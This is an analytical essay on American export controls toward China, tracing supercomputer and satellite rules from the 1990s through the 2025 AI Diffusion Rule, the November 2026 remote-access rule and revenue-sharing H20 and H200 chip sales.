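In *Trading with the enemy*, Meijer (2016) reconstructs American export policy toward China since 1979 from 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables. Meijer finds that a growing number of people in Washington, whom the book calls the "Run Faster" coalition, came to favor looser controls for the sake of national security. They thought that the United States would keep its military lead by staying ahead in technology, and that this required healthy technology companies.

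Their argument relied on a change in who paid for research. The Pentagon had funded much of it during the Cold War, but by the 1990s the armed forces increasingly bought commercial technology. Companies paid for their research by selling current products, so controls that reduced those sales might let foreign competitors overtake them. ITIF makes much the same argument about chips today.

Computer and satellite companies also lobbied for looser rules, mostly because they wanted the sales, and officials could defend those rules as good for the military. Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory usually explains how restrictions get passed, but here a similar pairing helped to remove them.

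The "Control Hawks" resisted the Clinton administration's push for looser rules. Alter (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, notes that Meijer places them mainly in Congress, with some support in think tanks and among former and career Pentagon officials. Their base in Congress helps explain why they turned to legislation. The administration ran the licensing system, so its opponents needed a law to bind it.

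Alter raises two useful objections to Meijer's account. First, it makes opponents of controls seem to put profit before security, when some Cold War advocates of trade believed that trade would make the country safer. Second, Meijer did the research when the Departments of Commerce, State and Defense all publicly backed reform. Their agreement was unusual, and there were still hawks on export controls.

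The second objection matters for the book's main conclusion, which Meijer calls the "hopelessness of containment". Meijer argues that the United States could no longer restrict China's technology as it had the Soviet Union's, because of weaker cooperation among allies, the worldwide spread of commercial technology, China's own progress and pressure from American business. All four reasons still apply to some degree, but six years after the book appeared, the United States cut China off from the best AI chips. How much control it has lost therefore seems to depend on the technology.

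### Supercomputers and the rising threshold

A supercomputer of the early 1990s was usually a single large machine, and American and Japanese companies dominated the market. The two governments had coordinated supercomputer exports since 1984. Officials worried especially about nuclear weapons, because a country with data from past tests can use a powerful computer to simulate explosions and run fewer real tests.

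The rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), much as later rules scored AI chips. In 1992 an exporter needed a license for anything above 195 MTOPS. The United States then loosened its rules without Japan's agreement. It proposed a limit of 2,000 MTOPS under their joint arrangement, but Japan protested and accepted only 1,500.

Clinton announced a much larger change in October 1995, after a Stanford University study concluded that the spread of computing made the existing controls hard to sustain. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the study and found in 1998 that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them.

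The new rules, issued in January 1996, sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, according to testimony by GAO official Johnson (2000). Exporters needed a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in these countries, but for civilian buyers they needed one only above 7,000 MTOPS. Exporters had to determine for themselves which kind of buyer they had.

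*1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* records that in 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without licenses. Russia reportedly put 16 IBM machines in the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military.

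As a remedy, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, proposed in April 1997 to require a license for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to a tier 3 country. The group's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that a House committee added the idea to the defense bill, and that it passed the House but failed in the Senate, both by large margins. The computer industry and the White House fought it, and Vice President Al Gore personally contacted key members of Congress.

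Negotiators for the two chambers compromised by requiring notice instead of a license. Clinton signed the defense bill for fiscal 1998 on November 18, 1997, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) put the requirement into effect the following February. For a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to a civilian buyer in tier 3, the procedure had three steps:

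1. The exporter notified the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the government's arms control agency.
2. Those agencies had ten days, counted from the notice's registration, to object in writing.
3. If any one of them objected, the exporter needed a license. Otherwise it could ship the computer.

Commerce also had to check each computer after delivery, although China was refusing all such checks at the time. The president could raise the 2,000 threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. Congress did not review individual sales, which it would do under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

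Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, warned that the ten-day notices could cause a "bureaucratic logjam". This looks exaggerated, since the administration's own testimony implied about two shipments a week. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, was more accurate in predicting that faster computers would soon make the provision absurd. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, well above the original threshold for notice.

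Successive administrations avoided that absurdity by raising the limits. The figures from 1996 onward are for tier 3, and they cover only civilian buyers until 2000, when the government stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers.

| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Increase over previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
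| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The whole series comes from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and other government documents support most of it. The Bureau of Export Administration's rule confirms the 7,000 limit, and GAO confirms the 28,000 limit. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) confirms the last two figures and counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. The table gives the same totals.

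The documents differ on when the August 2000 change took effect. GAO describes the new license limit as immediate, while the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) explains that a waiting period set by Congress delayed part of the package. Both are probably right, because the wait applied to the threshold for notice, not the license limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson mistakenly present the 1997 law as partly a response to a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox, but the House did not create that committee until 1998.

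Computers were improving so fast that a limit fixed at 195 MTOPS would eventually have covered home computers, so the thousandfold increase doesn't by itself show that industry captured the policy. The January 2002 increase is better evidence of industry influence. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. President George W. Bush's administration then told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers that used 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and ran at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the ten companies and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials had not done a formal study of foreign availability because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

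The administration's second argument was that a buyer could link many ordinary computers into a cluster, so the State Department thought that limits on single machines no longer worked. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a stand-alone supercomputer. GAO complained that the report to Congress contained little about military uses, although the 1997 law required it to cover them.

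The law's procedures outlasted its original limits. In January 2001 Clinton said he favored ending the controls on supercomputers but had to keep them because of the statute. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statute. By then, the notices, reports and inspections that the hawks had preserved covered a shrinking share of computers. The inspections had also fallen behind, with a backlog of about 700 in January 2002.

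### Satellites under munitions rules

The main worry about satellites was the rockets that launched them. Companies liked Chinese rockets because they could be cheaper, and the United States had allowed American satellites to launch on them since 1988. After the Tiananmen Square massacre, Congress required a presidential waiver for each launch. American satellites were also subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's looser rules for dual-use goods.

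That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. According to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), an insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would arrange cover for more launches. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee and invited experts from Loral, its American competitor Hughes and other Western companies, but no US officials. Critics alleged that Loral and Hughes had helped China find the cause of this failure and an earlier one, and that their advice could also improve Chinese ballistic missiles. Both companies paid heavy fines.

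The companies' export licenses covered satellites but not technical data about rockets, so the offense could have happened under either department's satellite rules. Several members of Congress still blamed the 1996 change. The House set up the Cox committee to investigate, but before the committee published its findings in May 1999, Congress used the fiscal 1999 defense bill to return commercial satellites to ITAR and remove the president's power to move them out again. Connectivity Business' *US government report recommends satellite export changes* describes satellites as the only American industry whose export controls Congress had set in legislation.

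The law also affected foreign manufacturers. American restrictions applied to any foreign satellite with American parts, and nearly all satellites had them, so the United States could block launches in China regardless of who built the satellite. The French company Alcatel Space responded in 2002 by marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without any controlled American parts, which customers could launch on a Chinese rocket.

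American manufacturers' market share then fell sharply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) reports that they earned 63% of the world's revenue from making satellites in 1996–1998 but 41% in 2002–2005. It also repeats a 2007 estimate that ITAR cost American space companies $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. Breaking Defense reports a steeper decline in the American share of space commerce as a whole, from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008.

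Hoffner argues that the law explains less of this decline than people have claimed. The American share of satellite manufacturing had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. The industry also records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order. Many of the satellites behind the 63% figure were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied, so comparing that figure with later ones does not cleanly compare loose rules with strict ones. The low years followed the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. Via Satellite (2008) also cited outsourcing and offshoring as causes alongside ITAR.

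The timing also raises doubts about whether American export policy caused Alcatel's gains. The Space Review links the policy to a rise in Alcatel's market share from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, but the first ITAR-free satellite was not launched until April 2005. ITAR-free satellites could explain some of the increase only if the shares count orders rather than launches.

The law almost certainly cost American companies some sales, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for the whole fall of 22 percentage points. In a survey that the bureau began in 2012, 223 organizations said that American rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to overstate their losses, yet the $588 million estimate was only about 1% of the American space industry's revenue. It was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales, though,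 so exporters had good reason to complain.

Reform became possible when its supporters stopped asking for access to China. In 2010 Mike Gold, an executive at the space company Bigelow Aerospace, said that "you have to completely take China off the table." The Obama administration did so. Defense Secretary Robert Gates's support for a wider overhaul of export controls made it harder for hawks in Congress to present reform as a security threat. Congress allowed the change in the defense bill for fiscal 2013. According to the Office of Space Commerce, most commercial satellites returned to Commerce control on November 10, 2014, though the ban on sending them to China stayed in place.

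By the time the law changed, ITAR-free satellites, which reformers had used as their best example of the harm it did, had nearly disappeared. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had abandoned them by 2013. The State Department also found that the most profitable model had contained American parts that needed licenses all along. The deal suited both sides, since companies got easier access to allied markets and the hawks kept the restriction they cared about most.

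### Does CoCom's record apply to AI chips?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China. The first is that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, because civilian technology has military uses, crises create pressure to punish the other side, and politicians attack one another for being too soft. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to object.

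The second lesson is that banned technology gets through export controls. The Soviet Union stole and smuggled much of it but had trouble using it, because factory managers were rewarded for meeting quotas rather than innovating. Chinese companies are much better at adopting technology and improving on it. Lind and Mastanduno think scarcity may even be speeding up Chinese innovation.

Finally, controls cause quarrels between allies. CoCom's members quarreled even though the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of their trade. When President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, their governments told them to ignore the American order. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so those governments now have more to lose by cooperating. They also have no equivalent of CoCom through which to coordinate.

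Some of the evidence for these lessons is weaker than it looks. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the satellite industry's fall from 63% to 41% to American restrictions, but don't mention Hoffner's objections. They also treat DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that the chip controls failed. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed, so R1 is better evidence of a badly drawn threshold than of smuggling or Chinese self-sufficiency. They also expected controls to keep growing under Trump, who has since loosened some and tightened others.

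The small number of suppliers is the best reason to think that chip controls can work better than CoCom did. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the United States and its close allies dominate chip technology, but say the same was true of the technologies CoCom controlled. They are comparing countries, though, and supply is now concentrated in far fewer companies. CoCom tried to restrict milling machines that firms in several countries made, and in the 1980s American officials even insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Advanced chipmaking, by contrast, depends heavily on TSMC and ASML. If ASML won't sell its newest machines, no competitor can step in, as a French firm did when Toshiba at first refused to sell its milling machines.

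The foreign direct product rule also lets the United States apply its controls to most of the chip supply chain. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that the 2022 controls left China few ways to buy advanced chips abroad. For equipment the rule doesn't cover, Washington mainly needed the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands, according to the security think tank CNAS (2023). China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has never been able to buy ASML's newest machines. It has made fairly advanced chips with older machines, but a smaller share of those chips work.

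This reply is convincing about the near future but less so about the longer term. A ban on the newest machines gives China a strong reason to build its own, and Huawei has set up a large research center to try. Having few suppliers also makes each one more important. CoCom could survive some cheating by one member, but a Dutch decision to sell the newest machines to China would undo much of the American policy. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to its restrictions only "under significant duress".

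## Chips in third countries, from the AI Diffusion Rule to rented computing

By late 2024 the United States had strict controls on AI chip exports to China and much looser ones on exports to most other countries. Chinese companies could therefore seek American chips abroad by buying them through a foreign subsidiary, smuggling them home or renting time on them over the internet. The Biden administration responded with a plan to ration chips for most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned that plan and promoted exports instead, then restricted such rentals in November 2026.

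### Three groups of countries

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Its earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from a few countries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials explained that they now also wanted to control where companies built the huge clusters of chips that train the most advanced models. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups the country belonged to:

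- The first group was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license. They had to promise not to pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a top model.
- The middle group was most of the rest of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each country had a cap on its imports.
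- The third group was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the chip caps with the rationing system the Allies used in the First World War. Even friendly countries are rationed because BIS cannot inspect every data center abroad. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the caps as an admission of that limit. With fewer spare chips around the world, fewer could end up in China.

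### What a cap meant for Poland

BIS set the caps using the same performance score that decides whether a chip needs a license, added up over all the chips in a country. Under ordinary licenses, each middle country could have chips totaling up to 790 million points installed by the end of 2027. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives an H100 a score of 15,832, so Poland's cap would have covered about 49,900 of them (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Nvidia's newer B300 scores 54,000, so the cap would have covered only about 14,600 of those, or 0.2% of the 6.9 million that the United States would produce in 2026, by the estimate David Feith gave the Senate.

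Polish buyers had several ways to get more. Each customer could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The Polish government could double the country's cap by giving the United States security assurances. A company could also apply to become a "validated end user", which meant accepting strict security rules and a review by several American agencies. Validated companies had their own limits, which BIS set about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need.

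| Buyer in Poland | Limit at the end of 2027 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary licensed buyers together | 790 million points | 49,900 |
| The same buyers, after government assurances | 1.58 billion points | 99,800 |
| One validated company | 5.06 billion points | 320,000 |
| A trusted American cloud company | 7% of its own computing power | 70,000, if it owns the equivalent of 1 million |

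The last row shows the easier path for large cloud companies. A trusted company based in the first group needed only one authorization to build data centers almost anywhere outside the third group. It could put up to 25% of its AI computing power in middle countries, with no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. A trusted company's chips did not count against a country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Poland could therefore have had plenty of AI computing, but mostly in data centers owned by American companies or by local companies that the US government had approved.

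### Objections from companies and allies

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day the government announced it, calling it "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach." Shortly before the second Trump administration began, the company praised the first and said it looked forward to a return to its policies. Nvidia had a lot to lose because it earned more from selling chips abroad than at home, according to Fortune (2025). The rule favored the big cloud companies over some of Nvidia's other customers, but Nvidia gained nothing from this if its total sales abroad fell.

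Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* asked the new administration to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centers. The company complained that customers in middle countries no longer trusted it to supply the computing power they would need. It already met the requirement to keep half its computing at home, since more than half of the $80 billion it was spending on AI infrastructure that year was for the United States. Dropping the caps but keeping the standards would also have helped Microsoft commercially, because a large American company can meet demanding security rules more easily than a small foreign competitor.

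Anthropic supported the rule. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argued that keeping a lead in computing power through export controls was essential for national security and prosperity. In formal comments to BIS, Anthropic asked for changes to make the rule more effective against China, including a crackdown on smuggling. Anthropic and the cloud companies disagreed about the rule because it limited where cloud companies could build, though they later agreed about giving American buyers priority for chips.

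Allied governments objected to the ranking. The rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the first tier, and the European Commission responded that it was in America's interest for the whole EU to buy chips without limits. Microsoft, which had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland alongside Prime Minister Donald Tusk, reported that Polish leaders were asking why their country was in the second tier. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) also noted the limits on Mexico, Switzerland and Israel.

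### An unenforced rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS said it was acting because the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status."

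The companies' arguments alone don't explain the result. Fortune reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied the Biden administration against the rule and failed. Four months later, a new administration had power over the rule.

BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. The old rule remained in the regulations until then, leaving exporters unsure which requirements they could ignore. In 2026 BIS had to explain that chips for a company based in China still needed a license wherever they were shipped, because that requirement came from the 2023 controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

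The Congressional Research Service notes that dropping the Diffusion Rule also ended its planned restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centers in other countries. This effect got less attention at the time.

### The Gulf agreements and the full stack

In the same month, the administration signed an AI cooperation framework with the UAE, a middle-group country under the old rule. The UAE promised to match its spending on AI data centers with investments in American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to two state-backed companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, more than twice the three-year total that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed for all ordinary buyers in a middle-group country.

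A July 2026 announcement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) gave the UAE much more access, letting its government and certain approved companies import advanced chips without a license. BIS cited the 2025 framework as its reason for the chip access. It also gave the UAE easier access to military and other goods because of the country's support for American military operations. The Diffusion Rule had offered every middle country the same terms for a larger allocation, but under Trump the amount depended on what each government could offer, including money and military help.

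Trump applied the same approach more widely in July 2025 with an order that created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps finance and promote those it selects. The companies still have to follow export controls. The administration's AI Action Plan, issued the same month, called for exporting this "full AI technology stack" to countries that join an American AI alliance.

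Export promotion let chipmakers describe their foreign sales as a national goal. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) began by agreeing with Trump about the need to sustain American leadership. Microsoft quoted Vice President JD Vance, argued that exports would reduce the trade deficit, and pointed out that workers in Indiana were making electrical generators for its Polish data centers. It also warned that countries short of American chips would turn to China, as many had for 5G networks.

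That warning was weak in the short run, because Chinese factories couldn't make enough advanced chips for China's own AI companies, let alone for Poland. It is more persuasive over a decade or so, since switching suppliers is expensive. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes the controls, argues that American leadership consists of this kind of market position, and that shutting customers out drives them to other suppliers. Its best evidence comes from China, where domestic firms' share of the market for chipmaking equipment rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. But China was already funding self-sufficiency before the AI chip controls, so the controls can't account for all of that increase.

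Security hawks could accept exports to friendly countries but wanted limits and checks on them. The think tank IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* urged the government to steer where American computing power went, and to set strict import limits for any country, including allies, that failed to uphold American controls. The economic nationalists' complaint about scarce chips applied to sales to Abu Dhabi as well as Beijing. The UAE's promised investments in American data centers would increase demand for chips without increasing the supply.

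### How a Chinese company rents a chip

Suppose a data center company in Malaysia, with no Chinese owners, buys Nvidia servers and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. The developer's engineers log in from Beijing, upload their data, train a model and download it. The developer gets much the same benefit as if it owned the chips, even though they never leave Malaysia.

The 2022 controls did not stop this because they covered chips going to China, and these chips were going to Malaysia. The 2023 controls covered chips "for an entity" based in China, wherever the chips were, but BIS did not make clear whether a company that only rents chips counts as such an entity. Its general advice on cloud computing suggested that such a company does not. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had told companies that renting out computing power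 was outside the rules because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

Data centers in Southeast Asia took advantage of this, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Sales figures can mislead, though, because companies often pay for chips through Singapore and send them somewhere else. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

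The Internet Governance Project, citing Reuters, reports that by March 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was working with a provider called Aolani Cloud on a cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The cluster cost more than $2.5 billion. At 36,000 points per chip, it scores about 1.3 billion, equivalent to some 82,000 H100s. The cluster alone would have exceeded Malaysia's ordinary cap under the Diffusion Rule by more than 60%.

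Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. If he is right, they could have rented the chips or obtained them through diversion, and the two call for different remedies. Tracking chips' locations would help to catch smugglers, for example, but it wouldn't detect rentals, because rented chips are where their owners say they are.

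### The Remote Access Security Act and Nvidia's warning

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by mid-November. The bill would authorize the Commerce Department to regulate the use of controlled chips over the internet. Nvidia warned in July that the bill could have "a material impact on our business," according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*.

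When a Malaysian company buys chips to rent to ByteDance, Nvidia doesn't record the purchase as a sale to China, but it depends on Chinese demand. A limit on such rentals would therefore reduce sales in countries that the controls had barely affected.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, before the Senate acted, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. At the time, the Commerce Department was under criticism for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that American officials suspected of diverting chips to China.

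Under the central part of the rule, a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center in any country if the data center gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of computing power. Only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s are needed to exceed that threshold. In the table, "Chinese companies" also includes companies that are based in Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or that have a parent company there.

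| Where the chips are | Is a license needed? |
|---|---|
| On the way to a foreign data center above the 12-million limit | Yes, even if an American company runs it |
| Already in a foreign data center that starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit | Yes, and the data center's owner or operator is responsible |
| On the way to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |
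| On the way to the UAE | Yes, unless the sale involves only approved parties |
| On the way to Poland, for a data center below the limit | Generally no |
| In a data center inside the United States | No |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms the UAE requirement, which some early accounts left out. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centers already renting to Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue, so the deadline is in mid-February 2027. An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies, but not systems that generate anything new.

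Suppliers also have to find out who rents the chips they sell. If a foreign data center operator can't or won't provide enough of this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about any violation. Nvidia and the companies that build its servers therefore have to do much of the checking that BIS lacks the staff to do, and they have a reason to avoid secretive customers.

The limit is low enough to affect any serious training project. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster is over 100 times the limit. A company could try to stay under it by renting small amounts of computing power from many places, but BIS counts the combined computing power of data centers that work together. Separate data centers would be little use for training a large model. They would be more useful for inference, because a few hundred chips can answer users' questions on their own. The rule is therefore likely to hinder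 Chinese companies' training abroad more than their services to users abroad.

BIS will review applications case by case rather than reject them all, so the rule's effect depends on how many it approves. The rule also doesn't cover Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States, where American authorities can at least inspect the data centers.

### Doubts about authority

BIS also announced a new interpretation of its 2023 controls, under which chips have always needed a license if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. If ByteDance is the main user of the Malaysian cluster, the sale of those chips needed a license under this interpretation. The National Law Review treats BIS's new position with open disbelief, and it is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier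 advice on cloud computing.

The new rule has a similar difficulty. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals, and then regulated them without one. BIS would argue that it is still controlling goods, since the license applies to the chips and their use after export. That argument is fairly strong for a new shipment to Malaysia but weaker for servers that a Malaysian company bought legally years ago, which BIS covers by treating a change in their use as a new transfer.

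The countries on the list have mostly cooperated. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, but said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers should comply. Both governments want to keep buying American chips, and Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, and that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, praised it.

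The hawks had now recovered the part of the Diffusion Rule they most needed, without the caps that had united Nvidia, Microsoft and allied governments against it. American cloud companies kept an advantage over local competitors in the five listed countries but could no longer rent large amounts of computing there to Chinese customers. Passing the Remote Access Security Act would settle the doubts about BIS's authority, but the act would only allow the Commerce Department to restrict rentals, not require it to, so a later administration could permit them again.

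## Sales of H20 and H200 chips to China for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration reopened direct sales to China in return for a share of the revenue long before it limited rentals. By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese buyers, but few arrived. The Chinese government held up most of the imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

### From a ban to a 15% share

The administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 on national security grounds. Huang lobbied against the ban, and the administration lifted it in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* quotes Trump as saying that he had asked for 20% "for the country" and that the H20 was obsolete.

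The H20 was obsolete by American standards, but Moolenaar, of the House China committee, argued that officials should compare it with the best chip that China could make in large numbers. The H20 was well ahead of that chip, especially in memory. Moolenaar wanted a limit that would rise with Chinese technology and stay slightly above it, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without selling anything far better than Huawei's chips.

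Besides the H20 controls, the administration negotiated that summer over license requirements for chip-design software. BIS dropped those requirements in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output as Chinese demand surges* (2025). Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* reports that Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. He still refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips, which Nvidia had also requested.

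### The terms of the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also already be on sale in the United States. The exporter then has to meet conditions of four main kinds:

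- **Supply:** The sale must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- **Volume:** Total exports of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Customers:** The buyer can't be a military user and must screen anyone who rents the chips. The exporter also has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.
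- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

BIS measures the volume cap in processing power, but it compares each chip only with itself, so a cap of half the processing power is also a cap of half the number of chips. It counts all American shipments since the chip first went on sale. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow 1 million for China. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) also estimates a maximum of 1 million. Khawam puts it at nearly 900,000, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

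The supply conditions addressed the economic nationalists' complaint that American buyers were waiting for chips, but they were hard to reconcile with Nvidia's plans. In December, Nvidia told Chinese customers it might add production capacity for the H200 because their orders exceeded its output. TSMC would have had to find that capacity while also making Nvidia's newer chips for American customers. Nvidia said sales to China would not affect its American supply.

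Security analysts doubted that anyone could enforce the customer checks. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no policy could permit such sales and still protect national security. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s despite being on an American export blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The purchase shows that H200s can reach forbidden buyers, though the chips may not have come from a licensed sale.

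### Who gets what from a sale

Suppose that Nvidia sells $100 million of chips to Alibaba and bears the whole charge itself.

| | H20, at 15% | H200, at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba pays | $100 million | $100 million |
| US government receives | $15 million | $25 million |
| Nvidia keeps, before its costs | $85 million | $75 million |

Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The government's 25% would be about $600 million, leaving Nvidia $1.8 billion. The government would collect less if customs officials valued the chips below their sale price.

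The benefit to the United States also depends on who bears the charge. If Nvidia does, the money moves from its shareholders to the Treasury, and the country as a whole gains little. If Nvidia instead adds $25 million to Alibaba's bill, the country gains because a Chinese company is paying. Chinese buyers were desperate enough for chips that Nvidia could probably have passed on at least some of the cost.

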